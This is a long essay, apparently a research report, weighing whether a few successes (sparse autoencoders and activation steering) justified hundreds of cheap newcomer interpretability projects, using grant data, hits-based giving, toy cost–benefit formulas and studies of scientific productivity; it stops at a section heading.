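# Did a few successes justify many cheap interpretability projects by newcomers?

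## The newcomer projects and the argument made for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal numbers and computations. Engineers design the process that trains a network, but they almost never know how the finished network arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms in a way that lets researchers predict its behaviour or do something useful, such as control it more precisely. Interpretability also matters to people who worry about AI safety, because an honest model and a deceptive one can produce the same text, so nobody can tell them apart from the text alone.

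Between 2022 and 2024, hundreds of newcomers tried interpretability research, mostly through short projects with little funding. They worked over hackathon weekends, in training programmes or in their spare time. Most of the projects led to nothing useful. In the same years, sparse dictionary learning and activation steering became central lines of research, and newcomers had a part in both. Some people argue that these few successes justify the whole effort. Whether they are right depends on who was mainly responsible for the two methods, how valuable the methods turned out to be, and how much time and money all the other attempts took.

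### Activations, superposition and the two methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and a list of 768 numbers is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. Researchers tentatively assume that a concept such as "this word is a verb" corresponds to a direction in that space. They measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

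Networks are hard to read because there are too many concepts for each to have its own neuron, a single entry in the list. In *200 COP in MI* (2023), Neel Nanda, whose tutorials brought many newcomers into the field, gives the example of GPT-2 Small, a language model that distinguishes about 50,000 tokens using lists of only 768 numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction among the activations.

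In a small example, two numbers represent five concepts. Each concept has an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to a corner, and the arrows are numbered in order, 72 degrees apart. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a toy network learns this arrangement in training. If only concept 1 is present, the activation is arrow 1, and the readings are 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite corners. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only concept 1. But if concepts 1 and 3 are present together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at corner 2. The reading is then 0.62 for concept 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for concepts 1 and 3.

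Superposition works well only if concepts rarely occur together. If two concepts occur independently, each with probability *p*, exactly one is present about 2*p* of the time and both are present *p*² of the time. At *p* = 1%, exactly one is present in about one case in fifty and both in one case in ten thousand, so a network can get the second kind of case wrong with little effect on its overall performance.

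Because of superposition, a single neuron responds to a mix of unrelated concepts, and researchers don't know which directions are useful. They can search for these directions with sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions, usually with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs.

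### How newcomers came in

In December 2022 Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts written mainly for people new to the field. The series covers nine areas, from tiny language models to image models and game-playing agents, and Nanda graded the problems from A to D by difficulty. Problems graded A should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and those graded B are likely to take at least several weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs a plan. Nanda called the time estimates very rough guesses.

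The list came with teaching material. In a companion post, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda advised learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models. ARENA, a coding course in London, put its exercises online for free, including a chapter on interpretability. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, held one on interpretability, and Nanda wrote a guide for participants.

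MATS, formerly SERI MATS, gave newcomers a more formal way into the field by pairing trainees, called scholars, with established researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists a grant of $316,000 to the programme in June 2022, when it lasted eight weeks. Its scholars were new to AI safety, but most had done technical work before. In a 2023 reply to people who thought the field was growing too fast, MATS described its median scholar as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and said only 10% were undergraduates. People with such training had other good uses for their time, which should be counted when judging whether the projects were worthwhile.

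Others entered the field by posting on the forums its researchers used. In 2022 staff at the company Conjecture posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover known concepts built into artificial activations. The code was proprietary, so *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later repeated the artificial-data part and released code that anyone could extend. Someone without an institution behind them could do this kind of work and have specialists read it.

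Few fields of AI research cost as little to enter as interpretability. In the hackathon guide *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda told participants to copy code from an existing demonstration into a free online notebook, which came with a free graphics processor, and to study a smallish model that someone else had trained. Nanda's software library, TransformerLens, could load a dozen miniature language models of one to four layers. Experiments on models that small run quickly, so beginners soon find out whether an idea is wrong. Nanda thought the bar for entry could be much lower than in other areas of alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

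Nanda also said that these projects are harder to do well than to start. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda reports seeing several toy-model projects fail because the toy left out a key part of the real problem, and admits to a similar mistake. Nanda once put a component in the wrong place in a toy network, got results that "looked very interesting at first", and only later saw that the set-up was misguided. Mentors can catch such errors, but few were available.

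Nobody kept good records of who tried which problems. The list had a public spreadsheet where people could sign up for problems. On its superposition page, *Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, two people signed up for five of the 44 problems between them. Signing up was voluntary, so the true number of attempts must be higher, but the spreadsheet doesn't show how much higher.

### What the list missed

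In July 2024 Nanda wrote at the top of *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the series was "fairly out of date" and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. Nanda noted, for example, that it did not discuss SAEs, which by then were one of the more interesting areas.

The gap is clearest in the January 2023 post on superposition. Nanda asked there whether researchers could identify all the directions that correspond to concepts, which is the question SAEs address, but he did not propose training an SAE in any of the post's 45 problems. His closest suggestions were to search for one known concept at a time, or to make a network so wide that superposition might go away. A later note at the top of the post says that the work on SAEs "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here".

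Nanda, a well-informed specialist, listed promising problems in the field and left out sparse autoencoders, which would dominate it within two years. This is some evidence that topics are hard to choose in advance, but it is weaker than it looks. Nanda was picking problems on which beginners could make quick progress, and warned readers that many important directions were missing for that reason. And Conjecture's team had already settled on sparse autoencoders in 2022, giving the superposition hypothesis as their reason.

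Lists written afterwards have the opposite fault. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published its own project ideas when Nanda's list was more than a year and a half old. Its researchers said such lists had been very useful to people breaking into the field, but many of the ideas were no longer at the frontier. Their own list opens with a long section on sparse dictionary learning. A newcomer who followed it would have joined many others working on a known success, which is a different bet from the one the early newcomers made.

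### The hits-based argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument for the newcomer projects in full. The closest is a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many individual researchers. The report covers 141 grants paid between May 2023 and March 2024, and the grants it highlights include both successes. The fund had paid Logan Smith, a member of one of the teams behind SAEs, $40,000 every six months for two years. It also gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn finished forum posts on activation steering into academic papers. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, disclaims expertise in the field but ranks the SAE work among "the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023".

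In the same report, Zhang appeals to "hits-based giving", the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's name for backing many risky projects in the hope of a few very large successes. But Zhang does so in the write-up of an unrelated grant, for websites and other digital infrastructure, to explain why the fund leans towards a project that one manager loves over one that everybody mildly likes. Zhang and colleagues do not claim anywhere in the report that the two interpretability successes make up for the attempts that failed.

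There are other arguments for small exploratory projects. Nanda told beginners that if a project flops but they gain skills and experience, "that's still a big win", which would be true even if no newcomer's project ever succeeded. MATS said that since summer 2022 it had been trying to "parallelize" AI safety research, with many people working on many things at once, and that slower, serial research would make more sense if advanced AI were further off. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd compared the programme to an index fund and spoke of a "massive portfolio with a few moonshots in". He was talking about all of AI safety, not about interpretability.

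The hits-based argument about interpretability is therefore a reconstruction from general defences of this kind. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The attempts were cheap, counting people's time as well as money.
2. Most of the value of such research comes from a few projects.
3. Nobody could have picked out those few beforehand.
4. The newcomer projects produced the two big successes, sparse dictionary learning and activation steering.
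5. The value of those successes exceeds the cost of all the attempts, including the failures.

If all five hold, the newcomer projects were worthwhile as a whole. Each of them could be false.

Computing was cheap and often free, but a stipend of $40,000 for six months is not trivial, and the larger loss may be the work that a capable graduate student and a scarce mentor would otherwise have done. It is plausible that a few projects produce most of the value in research generally, but this leaves open how to recognise them. A hit here means a project whose results many later researchers build on. Sparse dictionary learning clearly qualifies. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called it the most popular family of methods for breaking a network into parts without labelled examples, though its popularity among researchers does not show that it has made any AI system safer.

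The claim that nobody could pick the winners is too strong if taken literally, and the people who fund research this way do not act as if they believe it. The Long-Term Future Fund approved 159 of 825 applications in the period its payout report covers, and its preference for projects that excite one manager makes sense only if a manager's excitement is some evidence of a project's merit. MATS mentors also choose their scholars. A defender can make the weaker claim that selection was too unreliable for a handful of chosen projects to have done as well as the full set. This is enough for the argument, but whether it is true depends on how good the selection could have been.

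Credit for the successes is disputed. MATS features the 2023 sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper and the activation steering work on its website as work by its fellows. A senior figure in technical safety who saw a draft of the payout report told Zhang that Anthropic's SAE work, published around the same time, was much more valuable than the independent work. The argument depends on the counterfactual share, the part of the successes' value that would have come later or not at all without the newcomers. It holds only if *sV* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the value of the two successes, *s* is the counterfactual share and *C* is the total cost of all the projects. If *V* is 100, *C* is 30 and *s* is one fifth, *sV* is 20 and the argument fails, even though the successes are worth more than three times the total cost.

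Even a sound version of the argument supports only one of three conclusions that people tend to confuse. The first is that some newcomer work was worthwhile, and the second is that the whole effort was worthwhile. The third and strongest is that even the last hundred projects were worthwhile, so stopping earlier would have been a mistake.

The return on all the projects together can differ greatly from the return on some of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 projects cost one unit each, and the only two successes, both among the first hundred, were each worth 200 units more than what would have happened anyway. The gain is 400 units and the cost is 300, so the projects were worthwhile as a whole, even though the last hundred cost 100 units and returned nothing. If each project had cost two units instead, the whole set would have lost 200 units, even though each success would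 still have returned a hundred times its cost.

The lack of hits among the last hundred projects also doesn't prove that they were a mistake, because a gamble should be judged by the odds at the time. If each late project had a 1% chance of another 200-unit hit, it was worth two units on average, double its original cost of one unit. A hundred such projects would still produce no hits more than a third of the time. It is unclear whether the odds were anywhere near that good by 2024. Better tools and clearer teaching should have improved them, but the easiest discoveries are made first, and by then many newcomers were refining SAEs in competition with Anthropic and other well-funded teams.

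## When many cheap attempts beat a few careful ones

The general case for accepting many failures comes from philanthropy. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker he then helped to run, was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while the other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, and he regarded them as equally promising.

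At a 10% chance of success, the risky grant in this example only matches the safe one. At 5%, it prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant, and funders can rarely tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance. Karnofsky expected risky grants to come out ahead mainly because of history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that may have saved over a billion people from starvation. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thought that one success of this size could make up for many failures, and argued that venture capital already works this way. He also argued that philanthropists are freer than governments and investors to support unproven ideas.

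### Bold bets and open entry

Karnofsky believed that some risky projects are much more promising than others, so he did not recommend backing bold projects at random. He thought funders should either learn a field in depth or rely on someone they trust who knows it as well as anyone in the world. He also thought they should ask how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded, because rare successes have to be large, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that Open Philanthropy spent about two years just choosing which causes to work on, and that much of its philosophy was about finding great people and giving them freedom.

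Open entry for newcomers only partly meets these conditions. Nanda knows the field very well, so people who took a problem from his list had expert help in choosing a topic. But he picked problems on which beginners could make quick progress, and those aren't necessarily the ones that would do the most good if solved. Anyone could take a problem from the list, so nobody selected the people. Karnofsky warned that funders with a shallow understanding of a field tend to duplicate what others already fund, or to back projects that better-informed people have rejected for good reasons. A newcomer who chooses a topic alone can easily make either mistake.

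At worst, a single small project wastes a few weeks of someone's time and produces a wrong result that may mislead a few readers. These harms matter more when several hundred people run such projects.

One passage in Karnofsky's essay fits open entry better. He was more optimistic about a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them, and the better ideas gain support as they prove their worth, than about one where everybody first agrees on what to pursue. Interpretability between 2022 and 2024 was fairly close to this. Newcomers posted their results on public forums, and specialists could build on whatever looked useful. Selection still happened, but only after people had spent time on the failures.

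The Long-Term Future Fund and the MATS mentors selected some newcomers beforehand. If the two successes came from people chosen this way, those successes are evidence for careful bets of the kind Karnofsky recommended, and much weaker evidence for hackathons and public lists of problems.

### A formula for the net value

The costs and benefits of a set of projects fit into one formula:

Net value = *N* × (*p* × *k* × *V* − *c* − *o* − *n*)

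*N* is the number of projects, and *p* is the chance that a project is a hit. *V* is the value of a hit minus what other researchers spend building on it, and *k* is the counterfactual share of *V*. For each project, *c* is the money spent, *o* is the opportunity cost (the value of the best other use of the newcomer's and the mentor's time), and *n* is the harm from noise, meaning weak, wrong or redundant results. Multiplying out gives the same comparison as *sV* against *C*, except that *k* replaces *s* and *V* is now the value of one hit instead of two. If newcomers learn useful skills from a failed project, the value of those skills reduces *o*.

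A change in *k* alone can reverse the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project's burden is 0.2 units in money, 0.6 in people's time and 0.2 in noise, or one unit in total. If *p* is 1%, *V* is 400 and *k* is one half, the average project returns two units and gains one, so 200 projects gain 200. If *k* is one fifth, the average project returns 0.8 units, and the 200 projects together lose 40. Someone who counted only the money would still report a gain of 120 units.

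Multiplying the average *k* by the average *V* can also mislead. Suppose one hit is worth 700 units but other researchers were about to find it, so its *k* is 0.1, and another is worth 100 units and has a *k* of 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 400, which multiply to a gain of 200 units per hit. The actual gains were 70 and 90 units, or 80 on average. This could be a serious problem in interpretability, because the most valuable ideas are also likely to attract well-funded teams. It is safer to multiply *k* by *V* for each hit and then add up the results.

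The formula also implies that, if all hits are equally valuable, the better approach is the one with the higher chance of a hit per unit of cost. Suppose 200 cheap projects each have a 1% chance of a hit, and the same budget would fund ten careful projects that each cost 20 times as much. If each careful project has a 20% chance, both sets produce two hits on average. The chance of at least one hit is also nearly the same, at 87% for the cheap set and 89% for the careful one. Many cheap attempts do better only if extra care multiplies the chance of a hit by less than it multiplies the cost.

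Another way to be careful is to screen the projects beforehand and drop the weak ones. Suppose that 100 of the 200 projects each have a 1.8% chance of being a hit, the other 100 each have a 0.2% chance, and a hit is worth 200 units. Each project still uses one unit of resources. Running everything then yields a net gain of 200 units, and running only the better half yields 260. But if the screeners can't tell the halves apart and drop 100 projects at random, the net gain falls to 100. Screening beats running everything only if at least 82 of the 100 projects kept come from the better half.

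If the AI researcher Richard Ngo is right that nobody can foresee breakthroughs, screeners will not reach that standard. But the standard depends on how much each project costs. If each costs 2.5 units, running all 200 loses 100 units, and even random screening helps by halving the loss. So a defender of open entry has to show both that selection was unreliable and that the average project was worth its cost.

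### How little two hits reveal about the hit rate

If each of 200 independent projects has a 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A programme of this size would therefore have at least one success to show its funders about 87% of the time, and the rest of the time it would have none through bad luck alone.

Estimating the rate from the hits is much harder. Two hits in 200 projects suggest a rate of 1%, but they are consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of two or more hits would be less than 1 in 40. The same is true of the chance of two or fewer hits if the rate were above it. The next 200 projects would probably produce no hits at the bottom of the range, but would average about seven at the top.

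| True hit rate | Average hits in the next 200 projects | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 3.6% | 7.2 | less than 0.1% |

A funder who knows only that the last 200 projects produced two hits can't tell which row applies. If the hit rate is 0.1%, the next batch will most likely produce no hits.

The uncertainty is even larger because nobody knows how many newcomer projects there were. If there were 600, two successes would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.2%. The calculation also treats the projects as independent, although many newcomers shared mentors, read the same tutorials and started from the same ideas about superposition. If one good idea led to several successful projects, those successes are closer to a single piece of evidence than to separate ones.

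Another problem is selection on success. People study an effort because it succeeded, then use its success to estimate how well such efforts do. Suppose ten research fields each attract 200 newcomer projects with a true hit rate of 0.3%. The chance that at least one field gets two or more hits is about 73%. People will want to know what that field did right, and will estimate its hit rate at 1% or more, over three times the true rate. Nobody will write about the fields that got no hits. Interpretability may have suited newcomers unusually well, or its newcomers may have been lucky.

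Karnofsky's historical examples have the same weakness. The Green Revolution and the pill are famous because they worked, and he gave no count of similar grants that failed. Wildeford (2020), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, found the approach plausible but proposed a study of how many hits it produces. A fair estimate has to start from a list of projects drawn up before the results were known, such as every project in one year of a training programme. Such a list would include the failures and show how many projects came close to succeeding.

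### The return on one more project

Even a reliable average hit rate isn't enough to decide whether to run another project. Suppose the expected number of hits grows with the square root of the number of projects, so four times as many projects produce only twice as many hits. If 200 projects produce two hits, the average hit rate is 1%, but the 200th project has only a 0.5% chance of a hit. If each project costs one unit of money and each hit is worth 150, the average project returns 1.5 units, while the 200th returns 0.75 and loses money. All 200 projects together make a net gain of 100 units, but stopping after about 112 projects would have made a net gain of about 112 units.

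The square root is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real curve. The other terms in the formula can change too. As more people work on the same method, it becomes more likely that someone else would soon have made a given discovery anyway, so *k* falls. Mentors run out of time, which raises *o*, and readers have more weak posts to get through, which raises *n*. But some of the work per beginner shrinks as more people join. Once Nanda had written his software library and tutorials, another beginner could use them with almost no extra work.

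Funders who favour risky projects face the same question. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) discusses where to set the bar for recommending a grant. When Open Philanthropy was unsure how to compare causes, it often gave substantial amounts to each, "up to the point of major diminishing returns". Hits-based giving, as its best-known advocate practised it, therefore has a stopping point, and a past success does not show that the next project comes before that point.

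### Do more attempts bring more hits?

Nobody has measured hit rates for beginners in interpretability, but researchers have studied hits in other sciences, mostly by counting citations. Citations fit this report's definition of a hit fairly well, since they show how often later work refers to a result, but they don't show whether the result was worth having.

The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that each piece of work has about the same chance of becoming a major success (the equal-odds rule). According to Sarnecka Lab (2017), he tried in 1997 to predict when in their careers scientists would produce their greatest work, and found only that it tended to come when they were producing the most work of any kind. Eminent scientists stood out mainly because they produced so much.

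Simonton (2021) argues in *Scientific Creativity* that hits are rare because an idea has to do well on several criteria at once. In his account the scores multiply, so a zero on any criterion makes the idea worthless. If there are three independent criteria and an idea has a one in five chance of doing well on each, fewer than one idea in a hundred does well on all three. Simonton concludes that scientists who want more creative ideas must also risk producing proportionately more uncreative ones.

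Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as an equation:

*H* = *ρT* + *u*

*H* is the number of high-quality works a person produces, *T* is the total number of works, *ρ* is the typical share of works that succeed, and *u* is how far the person falls above or below that pattern. The rule allows success rates to differ between people, as long as the rates are unrelated to how much each person produces. Some people can publish a great deal that nobody cites, and others can publish rarely but almost always well. Hambrick (1998), summarising Simonton's 1997 paper, gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who published only eight papers.

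Forthmann and Dumas tested the equal-odds equation on old data about 50 American neurosurgeons. The number of first-author papers a surgeon had written correlated at 0.61 with citations and at 0.86 with the number of those papers cited at least once. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.) The equation fitted better than a straight line with a free slope and starting point. But six surgeons had clearly higher success rates than almost all the others. The sample was also far from random, because all 50 were eminent and surgeons who published little could not be included.

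Two other studies looked at ordinary people. In *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity* (2015), Jung, Wertz and colleagues asked 246 people to come up with many ideas and had judges rate how creative the ideas were. People who had more ideas also tended to have more creative ones. *Not Quite Equal Odds* (2019) reports that the link between the quantity and quality of ideas depends on a person's openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. The participants in such studies are more like beginners than famous surgeons are, but thinking of ideas in a short test is very different from carrying out a research project.

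The equal-odds rule is a reason for a newcomer to try several projects instead of perfecting one. It is a much weaker reason for a funder to recruit more newcomers, because it concerns what happens when the same person produces more work, and new recruits may have a much lower success rate than the people already there.

### Differences between researchers

The largest of these studies, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016), measured how much researchers differ. It examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, counting the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. When the team randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing of the best paper looked the same as in the real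 data. Physicists were more likely to publish their best paper in the first 20 years only because the number of papers they wrote varied over their careers.

This is encouraging for beginners, since a first paper is as likely as any other to be a person's best. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper. But a person's best paper may still not be a hit by other people's standards. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations within ten years.

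Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether luck and hard work could explain who succeeds. In their first model, every paper had the same odds of success whoever wrote it, and physicists differed only in how many papers they wrote. That model did not fit the data, but a second one did. In it, a paper's impact is the luck of the project multiplied by a personal factor called *Q*, which stays roughly constant over a career. A physicist with a *Q* of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best one to get 30 citations on average. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 who writes the same number can expect the best one to get 250. Doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the best paper of the physicist with the low *Q*, but more than 50 to the best paper of the one with the high *Q*. The team concluded that people with a low *Q* are very unlikely to "get lucky", however much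 they publish.

If newcomers to interpretability differ as much as these physicists, many of the projects had almost no chance of being a hit, and a few people accounted for most of the expected hits. Selection would then be very valuable if selectors could estimate *Q* beforehand, but for beginners they mostly can't. The error in the estimate fell below 10% only after about 20 papers, and most newcomers had written far fewer. Open entry can therefore be defended without claiming that luck decides everything, because short, cheap projects may be a good way to find out who does this work well. This works best if the projects are hard enough to reveal ability and the people who do well then get support for longer work.

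It is unclear how far the result applies to beginners. Even the least accomplished physicists in the sample had lasted 20 years. UC Davis' *Research On Scientific Success Expands On Dean Simonton's Findings* quotes Simonton as saying that he had studied "the upper end of achievement", while the new study worked from the bottom up. The pattern held when the team relaxed its requirements and looked at six other disciplines, but the data still missed young scientists who left research after a few papers, as many newcomers to interpretability did. Sinatra and colleagues also don't know what determines *Q*. If education and good colleagues raise it, mentoring could make a weak newcomer more likely to succeed.

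### Small grants and patient funding

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, addressed the funder's choice more directly. They studied Canadian university researchers with grants from the country's main funder of natural science: 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry and 139 in ecology and evolution. They compared the size of each researcher's grants over four years with the researcher's number of papers, citations, citations to their most-cited paper, and papers among the most-cited 5% or so in the field.

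Their model is *I* = *aF*^*b*, where *I* is impact, *F* is funding, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, so a funder gets more impact from the same money by splitting it among more people. When impact was measured as the number of papers in ecology and evolution, *b* was 0.39. A researcher with twice the grant therefore published only about 31% more papers, whereas two researchers with the smaller grant would publish twice as many as one. Most other values of *b* were also below 1, though several were too uncertain to rule out 1, and the value for citations in chemistry was slightly above 1.

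Small grants also produced more hits for the same money. Two researchers with small grants wrote 20% more high-impact papers than one with a grant twice as large. The best paper from the single well-funded researcher had 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from a random pair with half the funding each. Individual results varied so much that a second chance at a big success was worth more than doubling one researcher's grant. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers.

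This is the most direct support for funding many small projects, but it has a serious limitation when applied to newcomers. The grants paid for expenses such as supplies, fieldwork and students' salaries, and the researchers already had university posts. In the formula's terms, Fortin and Currie measured *c* and left out most of *o*. A second professor costs the funder only another grant, because a university already pays for the professor's time. When a newcomer leaves other work to try interpretability, their time may be worth more than anything else the project uses.

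Everyone in the study had also already won a grant. Splitting money between two established chemists is very different from splitting it between a chemist and someone who has just taken an introductory course. Funding appeared to make no difference to impact below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though there were too few researchers to be sure. Because the study was not an experiment, grant sizes may have differed for reasons that also affected impact.

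Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants increased did not go on to have more impact, so they saw no sign that the funder could pick people who were about to improve. But the best predictor of a researcher's impact in one four-year period was their impact in the previous one. Track records therefore help predict impact, even if grant panels add little to that prediction, and most newcomers don't have one.

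*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, found advantages in a very different approach to funding medical research. It compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people instead of specific projects and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Those grants have shorter review cycles and agreed goals, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew one. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, but they also had more papers that flopped.

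Karnofsky would expect bold research to produce more hits and more flops. But the institute spent heavily on a few scientists with excellent records and gave them years to recover from a failure. The economists could not rule out that the institute had also picked people who were about to do well anyway. For newcomers, the closest equivalent is the Long-Term Future Fund's two years of support for Logan Smith. A hackathon weekend costs much less, but it leaves no time to try a risky idea, fail and try again.

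## Who produced sparse dictionary learning, and would it have come anyway?

Academics, company researchers and newcomers all contributed to sparse dictionary learning. How much difference the newcomers made depends on what they added and how close everyone else already was to doing the same. Knowing how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works helps show who added what.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

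An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Researchers call the entries in this list features. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers hope it stands for a single concept.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from Anthropic, define their SAE by two equations. With simpler letters, they are:

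*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *f* is the list of features and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. *E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, *a* and *b* are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible:

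Loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum in brackets penalizes active features, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

The pentagon example shows why the penalty is necessary. Take the five arrows as a dictionary of five features, and suppose the activation is arrow 1. The SAE can rebuild it perfectly by setting feature 1 to 1, or by setting the two neighbouring features, 2 and 5, to 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel out. Without a penalty, both answers have a loss of zero. With *λ* = 0.1, the correct answer has a loss of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.32, so training favours the correct one.

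The penalty also causes errors. Setting feature 1 to 0.95 gives a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total loss of 0.0975, slightly lower than the 0.1 for the correct value of 1. SAEs of this kind therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a concept is present. They can also identify the wrong concept. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together, their arrows add up to 0.62 times arrow 2. Using feature 2 alone then gives a total loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.2 for the correct pair, so training favours the wrong answer.

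To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and collect the activations, without having to label anything. After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature is active and guesses what the feature stands for.

### Dictionary learning before the newcomers

The mathematics is much older than the newcomer projects. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied vision using sparse coding, which also describes data as a sum of a few learned patterns. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) cites their work as an early example of sparse dictionary learning and calls the recent interest in such methods a resurgence. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the autoencoder version to papers from 2011 and 2013.

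Researchers had also applied these methods to language. Manaal Faruqui's team in 2015 and Sanjeev Arora's in 2018 used sparse coding on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's team looked for fewer directions than the activations had dimensions, so they were not trying to undo superposition.

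Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, gave researchers a reason to look for more feature directions than a layer has dimensions. It proposed building networks without superposition, using dictionary learning on ordinary networks, or combining the two.

Anthropic then tried all three, and gave up on preventing superposition after finding a counterexample in which training favours a neuron that mixes concepts even without superposition. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to concept A, the network can predict the right token when A is present but otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two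 tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. This gave Anthropic a strong reason of its own to pursue dictionary learning.

### Conjecture's report and the newcomers' follow-up

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who were paid staff at Conjecture, published the first report on using SAEs against superposition. In their artificial data, 512 known directions shared 256 dimensions, and about five were active at a time. An SAE recovered almost all the directions, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might rebuild the data well without finding the true directions.

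Their results on a real language model with 31 million parameters were much weaker. They couldn't tell whether the SAE had found the right features, and Sharkey later suspected they hadn't trained it long enough. They also saw tentative signs that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. If so, extracting the features of a large model might take more compute than training it. They openly discussed whether to continue, and said they were publishing early so that others could build on the work.

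In June 2023 three newcomers, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben, posted partial replications of the Conjecture report, and a plain-language explanation of it appeared on the same forum. On 5 July Smith reported more than 600 features in a small language model that each seemed to have a single meaning. One responded to dollar signs in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. On 17 July Cunningham reported that SAE features did better than several alternatives in an automated test of how easy they were to explain.

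Smith also seems to have found a mistake in Conjecture's method. The team had divided the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary's size halved the penalty on each active feature. This made it harder to find a good value for *λ*. Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly" and recalled, without being certain, that Smith had spotted the problem.

Other newcomer work on SAEs mattered less. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, from the third MATS cohort, tested different starting values for the dictionary, some of which made training up to about 10% faster on artificial data. Sharkey supervised this project too.

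### The two papers of autumn 2023

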